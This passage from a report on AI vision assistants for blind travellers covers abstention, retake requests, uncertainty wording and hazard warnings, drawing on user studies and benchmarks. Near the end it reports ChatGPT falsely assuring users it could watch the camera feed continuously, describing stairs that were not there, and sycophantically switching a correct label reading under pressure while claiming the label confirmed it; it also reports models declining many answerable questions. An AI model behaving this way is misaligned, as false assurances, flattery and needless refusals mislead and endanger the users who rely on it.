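The assistant can also ask the user to move the phone and try again. By the same rule, another attempt is worthwhile if its burden on the user is less than the harm of declining multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the harm of declining is 0.5 and the burden of each attempt, in time and attention, is 0.1, an attempt needs a better than 20% chance of producing a readable picture. Suppose the chances are 50% for the first retry, 25% for the second and 10% for the third. The assistant should then ask for up to two retries before declining. These figures are also invented, but later retries probably have worse odds because the earlier ones fix the easy problems.

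How likely another picture is to help depends on why the first one failed. People who labelled blind users' photos for the *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) could mark an image as unsuitable, for example all black or too blurry, or the question as unanswerable from the image. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) used finer categories for 926 unanswerable questions about ordinary photographs. The last column of the table applies these categories to a pedestrian signal.

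| What was wrong | Share of questions | What the assistant could do at a kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Object too small or lacking detail | 52% | Zoom in, without asking the user to move |
| Something in the way | 44% | Wait for the lorry to pass |
| Object outside the frame | 11% | Ask the user to turn the phone |
| Unreadable text | 11% | Ask the user to hold the phone still |
| Object absent from the scene | 10% | Report that it can't find a signal |
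| Answer needs outside knowledge | 2% | Decline |

Some questions had several problems, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Blind people's photos would probably show more framing problems. In *Right this way*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 26 people whether moving the camera might help with about 1,400 VizWiz questions labelled unanswerable. The annotators agreed that it could for 291 and that it couldn't for 230, and they disagreed about the rest.

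Models were poor at choosing which way to move the camera. GPT-4o could pick left, right, up, down, no change or no help possible. When moving the camera would have helped, it chose the correct direction 19% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing, and it often chose the opposite one. Liu and colleagues then trained small open models on photos they had cropped on one side. The best of these chose the correct direction 52% of the time, and it chose the opposite direction much less often. But across all six options, it was correct 54% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-4o.

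Current models may give much better directions, but a maker should test this before release. A user who follows a wrong direction points the phone further from the signal and may blame her own aim when the next picture fails.

### Instructions a blind user can follow

*Scene Text Access* (Neat, Peng and colleagues, 2019), a study with seven blind participants, offers a good model for spoken instructions. One of its apps asked users to photograph a room in steps. It said "Please move slowly to the right", then "Stop for snapshot" at the correct angle, and "Please move left" if the user had gone too far. The app measured the turn with the phone's motion sensors, so it didn't have to work out the angle from the picture.

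One app said "System processing" every two seconds during long waits. Another announced "No text found", because a user who heard nothing might keep holding the phone still, wondering whether it had taken a picture. One participant confused "rotate", which meant levelling the phone, with "move", which meant turning it to the side. An assistant should therefore use one word for each movement and ask for one movement at a time.

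Other studies support spoken directions, though not strongly. Vazquez and Steinfeld found in *An Assisted Photography Framework to Help Visually Impaired Users* (2014) that blind participants with guidance took pictures about as good as those low-vision participants took without it. Spoken directions tended to work better than tones or silence. Their earlier study, *Helping Visually Impaired Users Properly Aim a Camera* (2012), found that small camera movements were enough for a good composition.

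Guidance also has to tell the user which way to move. Blind people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* found one mode of Seeing AI frustrating because it reported only which edges of a document were in view, so they had to guess where to move. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes a prototype for photographing products that repeatedly announced where the item was on a three-by-three grid. Items photographed with the prototype were off-centre by 46 pixels on average, compared with 123 for Seeing AI and 127 for an ordinary tablet camera. Only four people took part, and the products stayed still, so the result may not apply to moving hazards.

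Some instructions are useless without sight. *Sighted by Default* (2025) counts phrases such as "look at" and "you can see", and references to objects by colour alone, as faults in an assistant's replies. "Aim at the yellow pole" has the same fault, but a blind person can follow "Turn the phone slowly left, and keep your feet where they are". Keeping the feet still matters at a kerb, where a user who turns her whole body may lose the line she had set for crossing.

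### When not to ask

An assistant should ask for another view only when the user can safely stand still. She can't do that in the middle of a road, on a level crossing or at a car park exit, and stopping to aim a phone on a busy staircase can cause a collision. Guide Dogs NSW/ACT's instructors won't talk with a caller who is on stairs or crossing a road. An assistant could copy this rule, and should ask for another view only before the user sets off.

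Retaking a picture of a crossing signal also uses up crossing time, and the "walk" phase may be nearly over by the third picture. The assistant can avoid this by asking the user to keep the phone pointed at the signal until it changes.

The assistant can ask the user for information instead of a picture. *Human–AI Co-Navigation for Indoor Object Search under Uncertainty* tested a system that takes occasional guidance when its search for an object is going badly. Guidance helped most when it corrected a wrong idea of where the object was likely to be. But the user was simulated, and mistakes are less dangerous in an indoor search than at a road. If a traveller told the assistant that she could hear traffic moving, and it reported "walk" partly for that reason, it would be presenting her own evidence as independent confirmation.

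### Making the reason for declining clear

The assistant should make clear whether it is abstaining or refusing because of a policy, since a new picture can help only after an abstention. If it says "the sun is on the signal, so I can't read it", the user can shade the lens, wait a cycle or listen. "I can't help with that" could mean either, and the user might even mistake a company rule for a warning about the street.

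Weighing the harm from possible mistakes can justify refusing a whole type of question. If no view from a phone camera could make the assistant sure enough that a gap in traffic is safe to cross, it should decline every time someone asks.

A maker can't assume that the model distinguishes between refusing because of a question's subject and refusing because of a poor photo. In the two-week diary study, most of GPT-4o's refusals concerned the subject. To test whether photo quality caused a refusal, a maker can ask the same question about a perfectly clear photo and see whether the model still refuses.

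The maker can also require a reason, in a fixed format, whenever the model abstains. A prompt in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) rules out guessing if the evidence is "occluded, too small, blurred, cropped out, or absent", and requires the most specific reason that applies. A separate code for abstention is also useful. *VisionTrap* (2025) had models return the number 5 when they couldn't answer, because some models' reasoning had identified a question as unanswerable but their final answer was still confident and wrong.

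An assistant can be right to decline but give the wrong reason. One method that He and Chen tested chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, but only 26% of its replies gave a correct answer or correctly explained what was missing. A user who hears "too blurry" when the signal is out of frame will hold the phone still instead of re-aiming it, and the next attempt will fail too.

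### Training and prompting models to decline

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) showed that a strict limit on errors can leave models able to answer few questions. The best models were right on more than 70% of questions in a standard test. When the researchers used the models' own probabilities to decide when to abstain, and allowed errors in only 1% of answers, the models could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions. The 99.95% threshold for "walk" allows a twentieth of that error rate. The paper also proposed a score that penalises a wrong answer more than an abstention.

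A more recent test shows that raising a confidence threshold also withholds correct answers. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions about videos. With almost no threshold, it answered 98.7% of them and got 23.6% of those answers wrong. With a higher threshold, it answered 63.7% and got 9.4% of those wrong. The higher threshold therefore avoided about 52 wrong answers and withheld about 53 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer would harm the user much more than a missing one, but not for low-risk tasks such as sorting socks.

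Ortiz then cut the number of video frames from 18 to 6. The model's median confidence stayed at 0.9, which he interprets as a failure to account for the missing evidence. The criticism is fair, but the confidence scores still had some value, because errors stayed at about 9% when the system answered 53.7% of the questions. Some questions also needed only one frame.

The simplest method is to ask the model first whether it can answer. He and Chen used 300 test questions, half of them unanswerable. Left to answer freely, three commercial models declined only 16% of the unanswerable questions. When the researchers asked "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?", the models answered no for 95% of the unanswerable questions, but also for many they could have answered.

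| Model and method | Unanswerable questions declined, before and after | Answerable questions declined, before and after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, asked first | 12% → 89% | 0% → 10% | He and Chen |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, asked first | 23% → 97% | 3% → 23% | He and Chen |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, asked first | 15% → 99% | 3% → 62% | He and Chen |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, extra training | 13% → 86% | 0% → 13% | He and Chen |

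A smaller share of real users' questions are unanswerable, which makes these losses more serious. In the diary study, the photos didn't contain the answer to about 12% of the questions. At that rate, for every 1,000 questions, asking GPT-5.4-mini first would stop about 95 made-up answers and block about 87 answerable questions. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 first would stop about 103 and block about 510. Some of the blocked answers would have been wrong anyway, but the assistant using Claude Haiku 4.5 would be close to useless.

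The trained model in the last row must label a question "answerable" or "unanswerable" before it writes anything else. The training rewards a clear choice and a reply that agrees with it. He and Chen had found that the model's internal activations already separated the two kinds of question well, even when it went on to answer both. But the training helped much less on two other sets of questions, where the trained model chose correctly between answering and declining 57% and 55% of the time, compared with 53% and 51% for the original.

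Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, changed how the model chooses its words and left its training alone. Some existing methods favour words that become likelier when the model has the picture than when it doesn't. This reduces guessing, but it can also suppress "unknown". The researchers therefore scored each possible word as:

score = *g* + α(*c* − *r*)

Here *g* is the log probability of the word given the picture and an instruction to say when the answer is unknown, *c* is the same without the instruction, and *r* is *c* with the picture distorted or removed. The weight α controls how much the picture counts, while the instruction keeps its full effect.

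They tested this on 512 VizWiz questions, of which 166 were unanswerable. With one version of the method, Qwen3-VL declined 129 of the unanswerable questions, up from 27. It also declined about 88 of the 346 answerable ones, up from 1, and its score for correct answers fell from 37.5% to 27.6%. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities.

Simply instructing a model to abstain involves the same trade-off. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) tested older models with an instruction to abstain if a question was unanswerable. With the instruction, Gemini declined 51% of the unanswerable questions, up from 14%, but also 17% of the answerable ones, up from about 3%. GPT-4V declined 88% of the unanswerable questions, up from 82%, and about 36% of the answerable ones, up from 25%. These counts include replies that expressed doubt but still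 gave a tentative answer.

The labels in such tests are also debatable. Professional describers answered 99 of the 230 questions labelled unanswerable, so a good model can lose marks for answering a question that an expert could answer. Developers can get clearer results by pairing pictures, such as a clear photo of a signal and one of the same signal in glare. *Dr. No* (2026) reports a paired measure of this kind, dual accuracy, which gives credit only if the model answers the answerable question and declines the other. A model that always declines or never declines therefore scores zero.

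### What users do after a refusal

These tests score the model's replies, so they can't show what a blind traveller does after hearing one. The penalty of 0.5 for declining assumed that the traveller waits or listens, but some will guess. If one refusal in a hundred leads someone to cross on a guess, and one guess in ten is wrong, the average penalty for declining rises by 1 to 1.5, which is more than the penalty for a wrong "don't walk". Under the rule, the assistant would then stop declining and report "don't walk" at every doubtful signal, and users would learn to ignore it.

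The maker would do better to make refusals more useful by having the assistant explain them. "I can't see the signal, there's a bus in front of it" gives the user a reason to wait a few seconds, which a bare refusal doesn't.

A user who is refused an answer can also open another app. An app that never declines will seem more helpful, but the user will get its errors instead of the careful assistant's refusals. The first maker's records would show only that its assistant had avoided a mistake. Other users will give up the trip. Troisi and Sauerburger count this among the sensible responses to a dangerous crossing, but a traveller who turns back because of a smeared lens has missed an outing for no good reason. If this happens often, she may stop asking the assistant about signals, even ones it can read.

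A maker could estimate these harms in a supervised trial by asking users what they did after each refusal, and replace the 0.5 with a figure based on their answers.

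## Putting uncertainty into words

Most of the ways an assistant can report a doubtful reading, or explain why it is withholding one, take one of five forms. The examples here are for a traffic light with low sun behind it.

| Form | Example | What the user learns | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "There's a 70% chance it's red." | How strong the doubt is, if the figure is calibrated | A high figure can sound like permission |
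| Hedge | "It's probably red." | That there is some doubt | People read the same word differently |
| First-person statement | "I'm not sure, but I think it's red." | That the doubt is the assistant's own | She doesn't learn the reason or what to do about it |
| Alternatives | "It's red or amber." | Which readings are still possible | It doesn't help if the readings call for opposite actions |
| Cause and next step | "Glare covers the signal; I can't read it. Shade the lens." | Why the reading failed and what might fix it | It takes longer to say, and the cause may be wrong |

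Designers have mostly shown an AI system's reasoning through pictures, such as heatmaps laid over a photo, and *Misfitting With AI* found that very little was known about what blind people could use instead. Some good experiments have tested wording, but the participants had time to think and were not walking when they judged the captions and answers.

### Hedged captions that people still believed

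In *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues first watched six blind people go through 14 tweets with machine-written captions. Four captions were completely wrong, and many of the 14 opened with a phrase such as "I'm not really confident, but I think it's…". The researchers had explained these phrases beforehand and warned participants that some captions would be wrong.

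The participants noticed the hedges but still believed many of the wrong captions. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people thought "our best days are behind us" and promised to prove them wrong. The photo showed her walking on stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman reconciled the caption with the tweet by imagining that the skateboarder was old. She had said she only half trusted the captions and normally checked photos with her daughter, yet she would probably have retweeted this one. Explaining away a mismatch like this would be dangerous on a railway platform, where a traveller who hears a hedged "open floor ahead" can easily think of a reason why the platform is wider than she remembered.

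Hedges that gave no reason also annoyed people. "He THINKS it's a plate of pasta and broccoli?" the same woman asked, and then wondered how bad the picture was. She wanted to know the cause of the doubt. Another participant found the confidence levels the least useful part of the captions, because he already knew that an algorithm had written them.

The researchers then ran an online experiment with 100 visually impaired Twitter users, who each rated captions for ten tweets. They randomly assigned each person to one of four wordings. Two stressed the chance that the caption was right ("There's an 80% chance that's…" or "I'm really confident that's…"), and two stressed the chance that it was wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's…" or "There's a small chance I could be wrong…").

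Wording that stressed the chance of error made people slightly more sceptical of captions that clashed with the tweet. Their trust in these captions averaged 1.8 on a three-point scale, against 2.0 for people who heard the positive wording. Trust in captions that fitted the tweet didn't change. People who heard the error wording also rated the clashing captions less helpful for understanding the image than the positive-wording group did (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5), and the fitting ones more helpful (4.0 against 3.8). MacLeod and colleagues found no significant difference between expressing uncertainty in numbers and in words, so they left that choice to designers.

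The effect of framing is small, and some of it may come from the strength of the wording. For captions with a confidence of 25% or less, the negative wording, "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is", expresses far more doubt than the positive wording, "I'm only sort of confident". The percentages don't have this problem, since an 80% chance of being right is the same as a 20% chance of being wrong, but the paper doesn't give the effect of framing for the percentages alone. People were also rating their trust, and the worst consequence of believing a bad caption would have been an embarrassing retweet.

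### First-person and impersonal doubt

Language models can express uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure," or describe the question itself as uncertain. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in an experiment with 404 people, who were not recruited as blind users. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most people had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. In two of the groups, the researchers randomly selected half of the engine's answers to include an expression of uncertainty.

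First-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") made people less confident in the engine and less likely to agree with it, and they got more questions right. Impersonal doubt ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…") had similar but weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. Even with first-person doubt, people followed some wrong answers.

The random hedges improved accuracy even though they gave no clue to which answers were wrong. They must have reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, since an equal reduction would have left accuracy unchanged. Participants could follow links and look things up, and the hedges probably prompted some of them to do so. A blind traveller can similarly check an answer against the sound of parallel traffic, but at a silent crossing she has no such check, and a hedge may only make her hesitate.

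An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear" is also ambiguous on the street, because it could mean either that the assistant can't make out the scene or that something is blocking the way. "I can't see it clearly" avoids this ambiguity.

Microsoft's design guidance, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, draws on this experiment and recommends expressing doubt in the first person, such as "I am 60% confident that…". It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users. For a vision assistant, those users are blind people, whom the experiment didn't set out to include.

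A hedge is more useful when it matches the model's confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* with 301 people in the United States, who again were not recruited as blind users. Each person saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored about 0.6 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, while the models' own token probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that their wording did not convey.

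In a second experiment, the answers opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence in the answers rose and fell with these phrases. The researchers then kept only the judgements in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This result only simulates an assistant whose phrases always match its confidence, because nobody in the experiment used one.

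Better estimates didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to correct a doubtful answer. But a traveller can benefit from hearing that a signal reading is doubtful even if she doesn't know what the signal shows, because she can wait.

### How people read the same hedge

Small changes in a hedge can greatly change what people do with an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many opening phrases and measured how often people relied on an answer that began with each one.

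| Phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The phrases in the middle are the most troublesome because a designer can't predict whether a traveller will act on them. Only about half the people (52%) would act on "I'm pretty sure". The figures all come in steps of four percentage points, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few judgements, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is less likely to be.

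The first phrase in the table, "not 100% sure", fails in a different way, because people treated answers that opened with it almost as refusals. A system that is 95% confident can truthfully say it, so a designer who added it as a polite caution would lead users to ignore answers that are usually correct.

Chat models also vary their hedges by default. The same paper reports that models produced "I'm not sure" 2,338 times, "I'm not entirely sure" 748 times, "not completely sure" 606 times and "not 100% sure" 336 times. A blind user might hear a difference in meaning where there is none. The assistant would do better to use two or three fixed phrases, each tied to a range of confidence that the maker has checked against results.

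Percentages avoid the vagueness of words, but Kim and colleagues cite research in which even experts misread numerical expressions of uncertainty. A percentage also leaves out the stakes. Under the penalties used earlier for the pedestrian signal, the assistant should decline to answer when it is 97% sure. It should not share the figure either, because a user who hears "I'm 97% sure it shows walk" will probably take it as a yes.

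Hedging every answer makes the hedge worthless, because the user can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong. If it hedges all of them, a hedged answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, the same as any answer. If it hedges 250 answers, including 120 of the wrong ones, a hedged answer is wrong 48% of the time and an unhedged one 11% of the time, so the user has a reason to check the hedged ones. The participant in the caption study who dismissed the confidence levels responded naturally to a warning that comes with everything. No one has tested how quickly blind travellers would stop listening to constant hedges.

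Selective hedging carries a risk too, because users may treat an unhedged answer as guaranteed. In the example, 80 of the 750 unhedged answers are wrong. The maker has to reduce that number before release, because rewording the other 250 answers won't.

### Naming the alternatives

An assistant can give the competing answers instead of describing its doubt. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) tested this with 15 screen reader users, nine totally blind and six with some light perception. The system collected nine descriptions of each picture, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

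Participants worked through nine pictures over a video call, with up to four minutes for each. They had a single description for three of the pictures and a list of nine descriptions for another three. For the remaining three, they had one description that merged the nine, with alternatives such as "marble or glass or wood", and a summary of what the models agreed and disagreed on. The researchers chose pictures that models were likely to get wrong, because the photo was poor, the task was hard or the question was a matter of taste. They asked participants to point out any claim that seemed unreliable.

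| | Single description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correct flags (the claim was false or speculative) | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Wrong flags | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of these flags that were correct | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The claims flagged per picture also include a few irrelevant comments and some flags on matters of opinion, which have no right answer.

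The flags suggest that participants objected selectively rather than becoming suspicious of everything, even though perceived reliability fell by almost two points. With the combined version, correct flags rose fivefold while wrong flags rose from 5 to 13, so a larger share of the objections was right. If people had been objecting at random, wrong flags would have risen as fast as correct ones. The result was even clearer for poor-quality photos, the kind a traveller is likely to take, where correct flags rose from 11 to 49 and wrong ones only from 3 to 4.

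Participants' judgement probably improved less than fivefold, though, because nine descriptions contain more false claims to find than one. Chen and colleagues don't report how many false claims participants missed or how many true ones they correctly left alone, so readers can't calculate a miss rate or a false alarm rate. The rise in the share of correct flags could also be chance, because participants made so few flags with the single description. The safest conclusion is that participants found many more errors and their flags were no less accurate. Lower trust was also appropriate because the pictures were deliberately difficult, but the study can't show whether people would become too suspicious of descriptions of easy ones.

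Participants found errors almost entirely by looking for disagreement between descriptions, which accounted for about 95% of their flags when they had nine descriptions. They can therefore miss errors that all the models share, such as the same misreading of a washed-out signal. They can also doubt true claims. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

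People given a single description had much less to go on. They raised 24 flags, 13 for a lack of detail and 5 for hedged language. One participant thought a description of a bar chart was very reliable because it didn't use words like "perhaps", though the chart was among the pictures with the most factual errors in their descriptions.

Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred hearing how the descriptions differed to hearing a single description, but participants disagreed about how the system should show support for each alternative. Five wanted the names of the models behind it, four wanted a percentage and four wanted nothing. Only two preferred words such as "moderately supported", which others called ambiguous or confusing. The percentage was the share of the nine descriptions that supported a claim, so a claim marked 100% could still be wrong. A user at a kerb might reasonably mistake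 that figure for the assistant's confidence.

Giving alternatives is particularly useful when the user can check which is right. One participant, told that one model had identified a medicine bottle as square and another as round, pointed out that he would know if he were holding it. Similarly, a traveller who hears "stairs or a dark stripe" can check with a cane.

An assistant can list alternatives when they all call for the same response. "Red or amber" means wait, and "stairs or a ramp, going down" means slow down. "Walk or don't walk" is useless, and it is risky because a user in a hurry may act on the first word. The assistant should say that it can't read the signal. This rule is based on the consequences of each mistake, and nobody has tested it on travellers.

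### Length, word order and tone of voice

A sighted reader can skip a long caution, but a listener has to sit through it or interrupt. For *Say It My Way* (2026), Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues had 11 blind people, four totally blind and seven legally blind, use Be My AI in the lab and then for ten days in daily life. Across their 418 conversations, the app's replies were more than ten times as long as what the users typed or dictated. The replies in a conversation totaled a median of 242 words in the lab and 160 in daily life.

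At a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute, 160 words take 64 seconds. At one and a half times that speed, they still take 43 seconds. Few pedestrian signals last that long. One participant said she wouldn't use the app on the street because it would make her less aware of her surroundings.

Participants asked for shorter answers when they were short of time. Some wanted a "hurry mode" that gives the bare minimum, such as a plain yes or no. A woman looking for her TV remote would have liked the app to say only that it couldn't see the remote, so she could take the next picture faster. For longer material, participants wanted an overview first and details on request. A plain yes or no can't express doubt, so a hurry mode would need a third short answer, "can't tell", to keep the assistant's shortest replies from being its most misleading.

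Long answers can also make people trust an assistant too much. Steyvers and colleagues varied both the hedge and the length of the language models' explanations. People were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and the hedge. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The blind participants who distrusted descriptions for lacking detail reacted similarly. Cutting a message to ten words may therefore reduce unearned trust, but it may also make users doubt messages that are right.

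Word order matters more in speech than on a page because the listener can act before the sentence ends. "I'm not completely sure, but there may be…" takes about three seconds to say, and a walking user covers three or four metres before she hears "stairs". But at a crossing signal, it is dangerous to put the doubt last. If the assistant says "The signal shows walk, but I'm not sure", she hears "walk" more than a second before the doubt and may already have stepped off the kerb.

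A sensible but untested rule is to put the hazard first when the message should make the user stop, and the uncertainty first when the message might make her go ahead. Steyvers and colleagues put the uncertainty first in all their answers, so their results don't show whether order matters.

Tone of voice could convey doubt without extra words. In *Toward Effective Communication of AI-Based Decisions in Assistive Tools*, Akter, Swaminathan and Kapadia (2024) played recordings of six actors to 151 visually impaired and 170 sighted listeners. The actors spoke three neutral sentences, such as "He is on a new medication", in a confident or a doubtful voice. Listeners rated how confident each speaker sounded on a five-point scale.

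At normal speed, visually impaired listeners rated the confident voices 3.46 and the doubtful ones 1.97. They still heard the difference well at one and a half times normal speed, the most popular choice, preferred by about a quarter of them. At double speed, their rating of the doubtful voices rose to 2.29, so some of the doubt was lost. People who usually listen to sped-up audio heard doubt better than those who don't.

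An assistant shouldn't rely on tone alone to convey uncertainty. The listeners heard trained actors in an online survey, whereas a traveller would hear a synthetic voice over traffic. Akter and colleagues also cite earlier research in which listeners took a slow answer as a sign of doubt, so a poor phone connection could make a confident reading sound hesitant. Tone can reinforce a spoken "I can't tell", but the words should make sense without it.

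### Six messages rewritten

These rewrites apply the findings to situations from the earlier sections. In the last column, "tested" means someone has run an experiment on that feature of the wording. Nobody has tested any of the full messages on blind travellers.

| Situation | Before | After | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible stairs | "It appears there may possibly be a staircase in the image, though I can't be certain." | "Stairs down ahead, or a dark stripe. Check with your cane." | Alternatives: tested with blind people, on picture descriptions. Hazard first: untested. |
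| Floor in darkness | "The floor ahead looks clear." | "I can't see the floor, it's too dark. There could be steps." | Stressing possible error: tested with visually impaired people, on captions. Giving the cause: untested. |
| Glare on a pedestrian signal | "I'm 97% sure it shows walk." | "I can't read the signal, the sun's on it. Shade the lens and I'll look again." | First-person doubt: tested, but not on people recruited as blind users. Cause and next step: untested. |
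| Signal readable, timing unknown | "It's probably safe to cross." | "I didn't see the signal change. It shows walk now. I can't judge the traffic." | Doubt first and stated limits: untested. |
| Platform edge | "There might be a platform edge towards the left of the image." | "Platform edge on your left. I can't tell how close." | Directions from the body: requested by blind users, untested. Limiting the doubt to distance: untested. |
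| Blocked pavement | "The image shows a pavement with several orange barriers under a grey sky. Please proceed with caution." | "Barrier across the pavement, about five steps ahead. I can't see whether there's a way round." | Effect of length on trust: tested, but not on people recruited as blind users. Distance in steps: requested by blind users, untested. |

The new stairs message opens with the hazard, which came eighth in the old one. It doesn't need a hedge, because "or a dark stripe" already expresses the doubt and the user can check with a cane. The assistant should use this form only when stairs and a stripe are its two most likely interpretations. If it added the same alternative to every staircase warning, users would soon ignore it as they do other hedges.

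The old message said there were no stairs when the assistant had only failed to see any in the dark. The new one says it was too dark to see, so the user doesn't have to wonder whether she aimed the phone badly, and it mentions the hazard that the darkness could hide. The assistant has to identify the cause correctly, however, or her next attempt will fail too.

The new message for the signal in glare leaves out the percentage and the word "walk". It contains one specific request because Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that general advice, such as making sure the room is well lit, often didn't address the problem with a photo. If the assistant can't tell whether she is still at the kerb, it should give only the first sentence.

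When the assistant can read the signal, the uncertainty is about how long "walk" has been showing and what the traffic is doing. "Probably safe" combines these into a single judgment about safety. The new message starts by stating that the timing is unknown, so a user who moves as soon as they hear "walk" has already heard the reason to wait for the next cycle. This wording is only for readings that have passed the maker's threshold. Users who cross many streets a day would tire of the message's last sentence, so a maker could test whether regular users need it every time.

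In the platform example, the assistant is confident that there is an edge but not how far away it is, so it expresses doubt only about the distance. Participants in the Maryland study had trouble using directions such as "top left of the image" and wanted directions relative to their own body or hand. "On your left" is correct only if the phone points the way the user is facing. If the assistant can't confirm that, it should say "left of where the phone is pointing", which is longer but won't send the user towards the track.

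The revised pavement message leaves out the sky and the colour of the barriers, which made the original longer without helping anyone get past. It also leaves out "Please proceed with caution", because a blind person walking towards a barrier needs to know where it is and whether there is a way round. The assistant can locate the barrier but can't tell whether there is a way round. Saying so lets the user decide whether to explore with a cane, turn back or ask someone.

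## Warning a user who is walking

A user who expects the assistant to warn her about hazards as she walks will take its silence to mean that the way is clear. But the assistant may have failed to detect a step, rated it just below its threshold for a warning, or crashed a minute ago. If she had asked about a platform edge and got no reply, she would know that something had gone wrong, but on a walk she may have asked nothing. The maker therefore has to decide how sure the assistant must be before it interrupts her, and keep her from treating silence as an all-clear.

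### Silence after a promise to speak

In a study by Chang and colleagues, the eight participants who tried ChatGPT's live video kept running into this problem. They used it to find objects and places in and around an unfamiliar building, while two researchers walked with them for safety. One man slowly turned a spice bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the label. It agreed, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round, so he concluded that it couldn't read the label. But ChatGPT only spoke in reply to the user, so it would have stayed silent whether or not it could read the label.

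All eight participants tried to get continuous descriptions, and none succeeded. One woman asked ChatGPT to mention obstacles, signs and lift doors as she went. Another participant suspected that it would describe nothing new unless he asked. ChatGPT assured him that it could see the camera feed in real time and that he didn't need to ask specific questions, but it described the first view and then said nothing more as he moved the phone. This mostly wastes time when someone is searching for an umbrella, and one participant asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times. If someone is walking towards a staircase, the same assurance could lead them to keep going without checking.

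ChatGPT also reported things that weren't there. It told one woman there was a staircase behind her, although her phone was pointing forwards and the researchers' video showed no stairs. It told another the lift was behind a wooden door, and when she asked how it knew, it said it had assumed so from typical building layouts. A wrong guess about a lift is a nuisance, but a blind user can't tell which directions come from the camera and which are guesses about buildings in general.

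ChatGPT also agreed with users too readily. One participant held two bottles that it had correctly read as ruby grapefruit. When she asked if it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer and claimed that the label confirmed the new one. A walker who asks "The path's clear, isn't it?" could lead it to make the same mistake. In an example from VIABench, the video test described earlier, a person on a fixed staircase asks why the escalator isn't moving. Two open models suggested a breakdown, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that these were stairs. Liu and colleagues found that commercial models were generally better at correcting such mistaken assumptions. Developers can test an assistant for this problem by asking about the same scene twice, suggesting first that the path is clear and then that it is blocked.

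ChatGPT's tone made its errors worse. It told participants "You're doing great! Keep going" while they were following wrong directions. One woman worried that a user could hear such encouragement just before stepping off an edge.

Participants used their own skills to make up for these faults. They listened for people using a door, and in corridors those with canes asked about signs and lifts but rarely about obstacles that a cane would find. The study covers eight people and one early product, so it can't show how often current assistants fail like this. But any conversational model can agree to a request that the app around it can't carry out. If an assistant can't monitor the camera continuously, it should reply, "I can't keep watch. Ask me again when you've moved."

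### Testing warnings that nobody asked for

VIABench tests this ability directly. People marked the period in each video when a warning would be useful, for 21 kinds of event, including stairs, obstacles and drifting off course. If a model warns within that period, GPT-5 compares the warning with a human-written one and scores it from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the event scores 0. The model's overall score is the average over all events, multiplied by 100.

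GPT-5 scored 21.9 on these unprompted reminders, compared with 62.9 when it answered users' questions. It scored 26.2 on stairs, 18.9 on obstacles and 16.0 on drifting off course. Liu and colleagues gave the commercial models one frame at a time, so GPT-5 couldn't compare frames to see which way the user was drifting. A product that supplies several frames might do better.

Much of the difficulty is timing. InternVL3.5-8B, an open model, warned during the right period for 43% of events, so better wording alone would leave most events without a timely warning. When the researchers chose the moment for it, its warnings scored 43.9. 43% of that is about 19, close to the 18.5 it scored when it chose the moment itself.

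The scoring doesn't penalise false alarms, which is a serious gap. LiveCC, a model designed for live commentary, spoke during 76% of the marked periods because it talked almost constantly. Its final score was only 3.1, since most of what it said was irrelevant to the event. But a model that repeated accurate warnings throughout a walk could score well and still be unbearable to use.

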